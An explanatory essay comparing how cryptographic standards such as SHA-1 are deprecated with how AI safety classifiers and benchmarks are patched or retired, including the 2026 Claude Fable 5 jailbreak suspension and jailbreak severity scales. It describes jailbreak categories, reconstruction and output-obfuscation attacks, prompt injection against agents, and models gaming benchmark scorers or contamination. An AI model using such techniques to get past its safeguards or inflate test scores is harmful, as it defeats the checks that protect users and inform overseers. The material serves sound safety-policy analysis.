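# Retiring and replacing safeguards and evaluations after their weaknesses become public

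## What a public break does to a cryptographic standard, a classifier and an evaluation

A public break is a weakness in a security component that outsiders can learn about and use. The component may be a safeguard, which prevents or limits harm, such as a cipher, a signature scheme or a filter on an AI model. It may also be an evaluation, a test people rely on to judge what a system can do or how safe it is. After a public break, the component's owner has to assess the damage, decide whether to patch, replace or withdraw the component, tell the people who depend on it, and later check that they have stopped using it. Cryptographers have done this for decades, on published schedules. Companies that run AI models have been doing it for much less time, and their safeguards and tests fail differently from ciphers.

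### Hash functions and collisions

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Someone who receives a file can check that it hasn't changed by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the sender supplied, because even a slight change to the file produces a very different hash. Digital signatures rely on the same property, which lets a signer cover a whole document by signing only its hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the hash functions that federal agencies use.

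A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash. For example, a toy hash function that adds up the digits in a message gives 10 for both "Pay 19 dollars" and "Pay 91 dollars", so a signature on the hash of the first is also valid for the second. Every hash function has collisions, since there are more possible messages than hashes. The security claim is that nobody can find one with feasible effort. NIST's *Hash Functions* lists this as collision resistance, alongside preimage resistance (nobody can find a message that produces a given hash) and second-preimage resistance (nobody can find another message with the same hash as a given one).

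Cryptographers measure the effort an attack takes in bits, where n bits means roughly 2^n operations. If a sound hash function has N possible outputs, two messages among about √N will probably share a hash, so its collision strength in bits is half its output length. A 256-bit hash therefore offers 128 bits of collision resistance. SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit output, should offer 80 bits, but NIST now rates it below that.

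### Safety classifiers and thresholds

A safety classifier is an automated system that decides whether to block a request to an AI model or the model's answer. It usually scores how likely the material is to be harmful and blocks anything that scores above a threshold set by the owner. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 are harmful. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier might block 12 of the harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. The 8 harmful requests it lets through are misses, and the 50 harmless ones it blocks are false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 might reduce the misses to 3 but raise the false positives to 600. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

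Real systems work with very low refusal rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In tests, the researchers set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. They then ran their final system in the background on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of exchanges flagged wrongly. It does not measure misses, which the owner can find only by attacking the system or by hearing from someone who has.

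A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so one person can find it and many others can reuse it. People looking for jailbreaks also learn from each refusal. An adaptive attacker studies the current defence and changes method to defeat it, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that developers should test defences against such attackers. Many developers instead rerun a fixed collection of old attacks, which is a weaker test. Nasr and colleagues got past 12 published defences, most of which had shown near-zero attack success on such tests.

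### Evaluations and static test sets

The simplest evaluation of an AI model is a list of questions with an answer key. If the list does not change in response to the system that takes the test, it is a static test set, and a standardised evaluation is a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model can solve half of all questions of that type. Its score should be about 50. Now suppose that 40 of the questions, with their answers, stood in the text from which the model learned, and that the model recalls all of them. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 60, for a score of 70. With a true ability *a* and a leaked share *c*, the expected score is

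s = c + (1 − c)a.

A reader who sees only the score of 70 cannot tell this model from one that saw none of the questions in advance and can solve 70% of such questions.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, can happen without a deliberate attacker, because developers collect text from the web in bulk and test questions are on the web. A developer can also optimise for a test on purpose. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaMA 4, which Meta fine-tuned specifically for conversational benchmarks. The paper adds that AI companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their own models lead, because a change disrupts the leaderboard and invalidates earlier claims. A developer may therefore be both an evaluation's most important user and an adaptive attacker against it.

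A system being tested can exploit the scorer. San Joaquin and colleagues describe an anomaly-detection test in which harmless samples far outnumber anomalous ones. If 95 of 100 samples are harmless, a model that always answers "harmless" scores 95 without detecting any anomalies. Similarly, an automated attack that learns from a score may exploit a scoring error without breaking the safeguard, so Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand.

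Some evaluations fail without an attacker. The best systems may all score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them, which is called saturation. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case a model can lose marks for a correct answer. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined.

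### The four statuses in NIST's guidance

NIST rarely switches an algorithm from approved to forbidden in one step. Its Special Publication 800-131A, first issued in 2011, assigns each use of an algorithm a status. Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, define four:

- **Acceptable**: the algorithm and key length are safe to use, and NIST knows of no security risk when users follow its guidance.
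- **Deprecated**: users may still apply the algorithm and key length, but they must accept some security risk.
- **Disallowed**: users may no longer apply the algorithm or key length to protect data.
- **Legacy use**: users may only process information that someone protected earlier, for instance to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

An October 2024 draft revision, also by Barker and Roginsky (2024), changes some of the wording. It defines "disallowed" as no longer allowed "for the stated purpose", which makes explicit that a status applies to a particular use. A simple yes or no to whether NIST allows SHA-1, for example, would be misleading. The 2019 text disallows it for making new signatures, with exceptions for particular protocols, gives it legacy-use status for checking old signatures, and accepts it for applications that do not need collision resistance.

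Under the draft, an algorithm that is acceptable or deprecated for protecting new data is acceptable for processing old data. When NIST disallows it for protecting new data, its status for processing old data changes to legacy use. A disallowed algorithm may therefore properly remain in a product for years, and an auditor has to find out what the product uses it for.

The risk of legacy use grows with time, and the draft treats encryption and signatures separately. An adversary may have copied weakly encrypted data years ago and can decrypt it now, so forbidding the owner to decrypt it would gain nothing. The owner should tell users that the data is no longer confidential and replace any exposed passwords or keys. With a weak signature, somebody may act on a forgery. Barker and Roginsky recommend treating the signature as invalid, and in most cases software should not trust it without showing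 a warning. They allow a possible exception where other evidence, such as a well-protected local log, shows that nobody altered the signature before the algorithm lost its status.

These rules cover US federal agencies, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. An organisation that finds a deprecated algorithm too risky for its own data should treat it as disallowed. The terms do not have quite the same meanings in AI. San Joaquin and colleagues use "deprecating" a benchmark to mean that people should stop using it for current and future models, which is close to what NIST calls "disallowed".

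### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers assume that the attacker already has the full specification. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cryptosystem's security must rest on its keys alone, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Auguste Kerckhoffs published it in 1883 as the second of six rules for military ciphers, which required that an enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. His third rule required that correspondents could easily change their keys. Petitcolas reads the two rules together as advice for any security system: keep few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each one is a possible point of failure.

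A standard hash function has no key, and its specification is public from the start, so a break reveals a fact about its mathematics. Hiding the design would only have delayed the discovery. A classifier's internal parameters and threshold can be hidden, which slows an attacker down, but anyone with access to the service can still send requests and see which ones it refuses. Nasr and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs and assume that the attacker knows the defence's design. A static test set fits Kerckhoffs's principle worst, because its questions must stay secret like a key but are slow and expensive to replace. Its score is meaningful only if the tested model has not seen them. San Joaquin and colleagues take no position on whether a benchmark should keep some of its questions private.

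### The three compared

The entries in this table describe the usual case.

| | Cryptographic standard | Safety classifier | Evaluation with a static test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one attack work on every deployment? | Yes, wherever the use depends on the broken property | Not necessarily; owners train and tune their own classifiers | Largely; every user of the test has the same questions |
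| Does a fix change what the attacker faces? | No, until users move to another algorithm | Yes; the owner retrains or resets it, and the attacker searches again | Only if the fix brings new questions or a new scorer |
| Is a tested replacement waiting? | Often | Seldom; the owner may have to build one after the break | Sometimes, but old and new scores may not be comparable |
| Does secrecy add protection? | Only secrecy of the keys | Some; it costs the attacker time | Yes, for as long as the questions stay hidden |
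| Can anyone tell that the break is complete? | Yes, for a collision: anyone can hash the two messages | Only by degree, against a chosen standard | Rarely from the scores alone |

Every correct implementation of SHA-1 computes the same function, so two files that collide on one machine collide on every machine. The same uniformity makes replacement easier to plan. NIST had already standardised the SHA-2 family when researchers published their attack on SHA-1 in 2005. NIST then held a competition for an additional hash function, which by its own account led to the SHA-3 standard of 2015. The owner of a classifier can change it centrally, perhaps within days, but has no comparable stock of alternatives that outsiders have spent years trying to break.

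Breaks differ in how they are proved as much as in how far they reach. A claimed collision is either right or wrong, and anyone with the two files can check it in a few seconds. Whether a jailbreak has worked depends on how much useful detail the model's answers contain. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier Anthropic system, an answer is sufficient if it covers a set number of topics from a rubric listing what a full answer would contain. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold at half the rubric score of a model without safeguards, and they called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it reached that threshold on more than five of eight target questions. A stricter or looser threshold would have changed the number of breaks they counted.

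A search that finds no break is even weaker evidence. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack one intermediate version of their system, and no single jailbreak got it to answer all the target questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside that bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Where the contrast weakens

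The contrast between a fixed standard and an adjustable classifier applies more to cryptographic algorithms than to the products that implement them. A programming error in one vendor's SHA-256 code does not weaken SHA-256 itself, and the vendor patches the code like any other software. NIST therefore tests implementations separately from approving algorithms, and federal agencies may use only cryptographic modules validated within the last five years.

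NIST can also narrow a standard without replacing it. FF1 and FF3 encrypt a value into another of the same format, such as one card number into another. In their 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky disallow FF3 but keep FF1 for cases with at least a million possible values. FF1 could therefore still encrypt a six-digit code, which has exactly a million possible values, but not a four-digit PIN, which has 10,000.

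Classifiers can have faults that adjusting the threshold cannot fix. In the older Anthropic system, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer alone. An answer that looked harmless without its question could pass, and more training could not fix this because the second classifier never received the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the request. Paid attackers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design, and they found 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The old rate would have produced about 4 in that many queries, so the result suggests an improvement, but a count of 2 is too small to measure it precisely.

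*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks on machine learning to its statistical, data-based nature, which a redesigned classifier shares with the one it replaces. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as many cryptographic systems do, if that amount is beyond what current technology can deliver. They exclude a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in 24 hours.

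## Judging how serious a public break is

When a component breaks in public, its owner first has to find out which security property failed, since an attack on one property may leave the others intact. The owner then has to work out which uses depend on that property and how much an attack on them would cost. Cryptographers answered these questions for SHA-1 several times between 2005 and 2020, and the break looked more serious as attacks got cheaper. AI developers had no agreed way to answer them in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on a new model because of a jailbreak that the model's developer considered minor.

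### The attacks on SHA-1

Finding a SHA-1 collision by hashing random messages should take about 2^80 operations. In *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (2005), Wang, Yin and Yu described an attack that they estimated would take fewer than 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. That was still more computation than they could carry out, so they had no colliding pair to show.

In *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) presented two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They estimated that the work took about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations, which used roughly 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. That much computing was within reach of a large company or a government, but not of an ordinary criminal.

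An ordinary collision has limited uses. The two messages begin identically and the parts that differ look random, so the attacker has to hide the difference in a file format that tolerates it. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as certificates in two different names, and computes an ending for each so that the hashes match. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, carried out the first such attack on SHA-1. They made two encryption keys with different owners' names, so that a signature vouching for one also vouched for the other. Although this attack is much more useful to an attacker than the 2017 collision, it took about as many operations, roughly 2^63.4, or two months on 900 graphics cards. They estimated that someone renting cheap hardware could repeat it for about $45,000.

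All three attacks target collision resistance, which several common uses of SHA-1 do not need. The hash-based message authentication code (HMAC), for example, mixes a secret key into the hash so that two people who share the key can check each other's messages. A collision search requires computing an enormous number of hashes, and an attacker without the key cannot compute any. Checking old signatures is also less exposed, because an attacker exploiting a collision must prepare both messages before getting the signer to sign one. Finding a different document with the same hash as one that someone else has already written and signed would require a second preimage, which none of the three attacks produces.

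According to the policy statements collected by NIST (2022), NIST told federal agencies in March 2006 to stop using SHA-1 as soon as practical for signatures, time stamps and other uses that need collision resistance. It continued to allow SHA-1 for HMACs, key derivation and random number generation, even after the 2017 collision. NIST later judged that attacks on SHA-1 in other applications had also become increasingly severe, and it plans to end every use that protects new data by the end of 2030.

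NIST gave its 2006 advice eleven years before anyone produced a SHA-1 collision. An owner who waited for a collision would have started migrating when the attack was already practical. The case for moving early was strong because attacks become easier as researchers improve them and hardware gets faster, and an owner can't modify SHA-1 to make them harder again.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

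Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, named Claude Mythos 5, for defensive work in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. In the general release, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic said that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026).

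Two days later, on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to sources quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it had commercial reasons not to raise a false alarm. It declined to discuss what it had told the government.

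An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. The two accounts are compatible, but they do not show how much Anthropic knew when it declined.

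The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the department withdrew the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

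Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the classifier's success rate against the reported technique at over 99%. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. Users had complained before the change that the safeguards were too broad.

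The 99% figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic does not give the number of trials or describe how far the test prompts departed from Amazon's. An adaptive attacker would change the prompts, and even a less adaptive one might try many times. The figure is a block rate per attempt, which differs from the chance of stopping someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic also monitors for misuse. It adds that in the few cases the classifier misses, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

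### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The government has given its reasons mostly through unnamed officials, who told Axios they were concerned about the strength of the model behind the safeguards. An administration official said other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official said models at or above that level should go through the administration first, so it could make sure its own national security systems were ready. A source familiar with the government's thinking also complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". In the source's view, Anthropic could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access, but instead dismissed the finding as isolated.

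David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that the model could return to general release (quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). Export controls were reportedly the quickest way to limit misuse in the meantime, and the officials did not present them as a permanent ban.

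Anthropic disputed both the finding and the response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the suspension, the company described a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling every model over such a finding would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It also said that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

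Anthropic later reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement did not mention. Anthropic says it gave the same task to other models, and every one it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concludes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and reached only tasks that the classifiers block out of caution.

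That conclusion fits the list of vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit code. When Anthropic later published its classifiers' categories, it put finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find under "low-risk dual use". It put exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which it intends Fable 5 to block. So the safeguard seems to have failed at something it was supposed to do, even if the failure gave an attacker nothing new.

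Much of this relies on Anthropic's own account. The company ran the model comparisons, measured the 99%, and reported CAISI's opinion that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported that opinion accurately, it is important support because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls, but it is only a general opinion. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not claim this.

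There is less outside evidence. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her reading supports Anthropic's description of the outputs. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed to get past those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI published this on 29 July, four weeks after the new classifier went live, so it is weak evidence about the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed in June.

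The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared the outputs in the report with what an attacker could get elsewhere, and found no difference. The officials' comments suggest they took the bypass as evidence about the barrier's strength. If a simple method gets a minor answer out of a very capable model, a variation on it might get a dangerous one. Showing that weaker models can produce the minor answer does not rule that out. Someone would have to try the technique on the tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but does not describe how widely it searched.

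The existence of a jailbreak does not by itself show whether withdrawal is justified. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If so, a rule that any jailbreak justifies withdrawal would keep every model off the market. But the proof does not establish how easy or dangerous a particular bypass is, so the owner needs a way to grade it.

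### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a method, which it had been working on with Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the multiple were five, a critical finding would be 125 times as serious as a low one, so an owner should not treat a handful of low findings as equivalent to a critical one.

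The level depends on scores along four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
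- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. The assessor assumes that the attacker already has the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

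Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns knowledge of how to prompt a language model. For example, if a jailbreak makes a model write expert-quality attack code, but only after a specialist in language models has spent days steering it, the jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level. The assessor may raise this level if they think it understates the real risk, but may not lower it.

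Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise a jailbreak's severity level. A narrow or unreliable jailbreak may still have produced one very dangerous output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak may exploit something so basic to the model that the developer cannot fix it soon. Or it may combine with other unfixed findings into something much worse than any of them alone.

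The finding in Amazon's report would be CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, because other models could produce the same outputs. The capability gain would therefore be zero, and the other axes would not matter. Scores on those axes might well have been high, since many people could have found and used the prompts if they were the ordinary questions that Moussouris described. An official who believed that the method gave partial access to Mythos-level abilities would have scored capability gain above zero, and the same ease of use would then have raised the total. With the scale, the two sides could have seen that their dispute depended on one measurement, capability gain, and made that measurement together, although the scale itself would not have resolved the dispute.

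### How a score changes with time

Anthropic's draft uses Log4Shell to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity depends on what existing tools can already do. Log4Shell is a severe vulnerability in a logging component used by many Java programs, and it became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw at that time, and no other tool or model could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbreak gets a model to find it today, the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

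A jailbreak can become less serious on the CJS scale as public tools improve, whereas the SHA-1 break became more serious as computing got cheaper. A jailbreak's score can also rise, because publishing a confidential technique moves its discoverability from the bottom of the axis to the top in a day. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and the owner should repeat the assessment when the technique becomes public or the tools change significantly.

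A jailbreak's score can fall without anyone becoming safer. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model lets an attacker do something no other tool can, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The first jailbreak's score drops because it now adds little, even though more people can carry out the attack. The FAR.AI results make this a practical problem. If two leading models can be jailbroken for under $300 each, an assessor has to decide whether to count their jailbroken abilities as already available. Counting them ties everyone's scores to the weakest safeguards on the market, but leaving them out overstates what the jailbreak being assessed adds for an attacker with $300.

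This is defensible for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, since a fix achieves little if the attacker can go elsewhere. It is less suitable for deciding whether a safeguard works, so an owner who wants to know that should separately record whether the safeguard blocked what its designers meant it to block.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later proposed a Jailbreak Rating Framework that keeps most of the structure of Anthropic's draft. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Tom's Hardware also notes the strong resemblance to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped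 to write the framework.

The Forum also uses four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up severity, ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood, and severity and likelihood together give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a jailbreak that offers little beyond existing tools cannot be rated high just because it is easy to use.

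The definitions of the top scores are more concrete than words such as "severe". A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs cyberattacks about as well as it would without safeguards. A scope of 3 means that the technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The Forum also warns that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security procedures. This warning is useful because the word "informational" might lead an owner to ignore the report.

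### Developers who grade themselves

An obvious objection to both frameworks is that the companies whose models are scored also write the scoring rules, and they benefit from low scores. A high score commits a developer to urgent, expensive work and may bring in the government. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scoring systems, and would prefer that an independent body own the standard. It suggests the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project, so this recommendation also comes from an interested party.

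The rule that nobody may lower the computed level gives some protection, because it stops a developer under commercial pressure from calculating a high level and then deciding that special circumstances make it medium. But the rule applies only after someone has chosen the four scores, which takes judgement. The protection is weakest on capability gain, where a single zero ends the process. A developer who wanted a low result could choose comparison tools that make the gain look small, without overriding the calculation.

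Capability gain is also the hardest axis for outsiders to check. Anyone can test whether a public model finds a particular vulnerability if they know the vulnerability and the researchers' prompts, but in the Fable 5 case only a few people had Amazon's report. The Forum's top score is also hard to verify because it requires a comparison with the same model without safeguards, which usually only the developer and its chosen partners can access. With SHA-1, by contrast, NIST had no product to sell, and outsiders could confirm the 2017 collision themselves.

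Having several companies rate jailbreaks is a limited check, because they all release models or sell access to them and would all gain from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor. Their interests do differ in individual cases, as when Amazon reported a company in which it had invested. They might also be tempted to score a competitor's jailbreaks harshly. Government testing is a better check. Anthropic has promised to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. However, the developer decides which jailbreaks are significant before anyone else sees them.

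None of this shows that Anthropic scored Amazon's finding wrongly, and Moussouris's reading suggests that Anthropic's description was broadly fair. The objection is to relying too heavily on a score that a developer assigns itself. A zero needs more support than an unusually high score, which is credible because the developer had reasons to avoid it. To support a zero, the developer should at least name the comparison models, state how many attempts each one got, and say whether it tried the technique on harder tasks than those in the original report. Someone outside the company, ideally the person who reported the jailbreak, should also score it before seeing the developer's result. If the two scores differ, the higher one is the safer basis for an immediate response while they work out why.

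Even an honest severity score does not measure the risk to a particular user. The two frameworks resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to decide how quickly to fix flaws, but the government eventually replaced that policy, according to Resilient Cyber. A CVSS base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can reach the affected machine, or what the machine does. The CJS axes omit much of the same information. A jailbreak would get the same score on a customer-service chatbot as on a model that can change a company's live systems, where it could do far more damage. The developer can rate the technique, but each organisation that uses the model has to work out what the technique could do in its own systems.

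## Choosing between patching, replacing and withdrawing

Once owners have judged how serious a break is, they can usually choose between patching, replacing and withdrawing by asking whether the weakness is inherent in the component's design, whether a replacement has survived attackers who knew how it worked, and whether anyone can undo the harm attackers do before the fix arrives. These questions were easy to answer for SHA-1, because the flaw lay in the function itself and a successor was ready. They are harder to answer for safety classifiers, because owners can nearly always retrain them and so are tempted to patch.

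| Is the weakness inherent in the design? | Has a replacement survived informed attackers? | Can the harm be undone? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Yes | Patch while the component stays in service |
| No | Not needed | No | Patch, and suspend the risky use until the patch passes its tests |
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Replace; if the harm is permanent, restrict the risky use during the move |
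| Yes | No | Yes | Keep as one layer among several |
| Yes | No | No | Withdraw without a replacement |

What the owner should withdraw depends on where the harm comes from. If a filter on a dangerous model misses some harmful content, removing only the filter would let more through, so the owner has to withdraw the model or the risky feature. If the component's own mistakes cause the harm, as when a detector wrongly flags people for cheating, the owner can withdraw the component.

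### Is the weakness inherent in the design?

In the first bug-bounty programme for Anthropic's classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* traces it to the software around the classifier, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had flagged the answer correctly, so retraining it would not have helped. Anthropic needed to fix the code that acted on the flag.

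Later attacks exploited the design. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "reconstruction attack" for splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and having the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that only a reader who has seen the question can understand it. Retraining could not fix this, because the old output classifier did not receive the question as input.

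When deciding whether to patch a component, it is more useful to ask whether another attack with the same cause would get past the patched version than whether the component makes errors an attacker can look for. Every learned classifier makes some, so treating them as a design flaw would rule out every patch. The owner can get some evidence by recording the cause of each break and the time since the last repair. If several breaks have the same cause, or the intervals don't get longer, patching is probably not working.

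### Patching from a few examples

Some researchers hoped that fast patching could make up for the lack of a robust design. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) noted that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of their release. It proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each family of them after seeing a few examples.

To test this, they took six known jailbreak strategies and gave each defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, using the same style of attack for different harmful requests. The best method retrained an input filter on these imitations together with harmless requests. On average across three models, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%. The filter let through about 12% of attacks when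 retrained with the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when it also had the imitations.

The altered versions tested the retrained filter less severely than an adaptive attacker would, because the researchers chose them in advance and nobody searched for ways past the filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around it. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but those requests came from WildChat, which had also supplied harmless examples for the retraining. These ordinary chatbot requests also don't show how the filter treats harmless requests that closely resemble an attack.

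Later work suggests that both limits matter. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. A fixed set of injections reportedly succeeded 2% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to the model succeeded 96% of the time.

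Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, found that retraining a detector to stop attacks greatly increased its false positives. They studied web agents, AI systems that operate websites for a user, and the malicious pop-ups that can mislead them. When they retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages, the attacks' success rate fell from about 90% to zero, but the detector also began to flag harmless pop-ups on the same pages. Its false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that see only screenshots, and to 76.7% for agents that also read a list of the page's buttons and links. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The attack success rate of zero was also measured on fixed attack pages, so an attacker who adapted to the retrained detector might still get through.

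Anthropic's Fable 5 patch in June 2026, a new classifier trained on one reported technique, was the same general kind of rapid response as the 2024 proposal. Some of that proposal's researchers had by then also worked on Constitutional Classifiers, which start from a stronger defence and use fast updates as a supplement. Rapid response is safer in this role because a defence that is hard to break gives the owner more time between repairs.

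### How long a patched safeguard stays exposed

A simple model shows how much that time matters. Suppose that a safeguard breaks, the owner repairs it, and after a while someone finds the next break. If this cycle repeats, then

exposed share of time = repair time / (time to next break + repair time).

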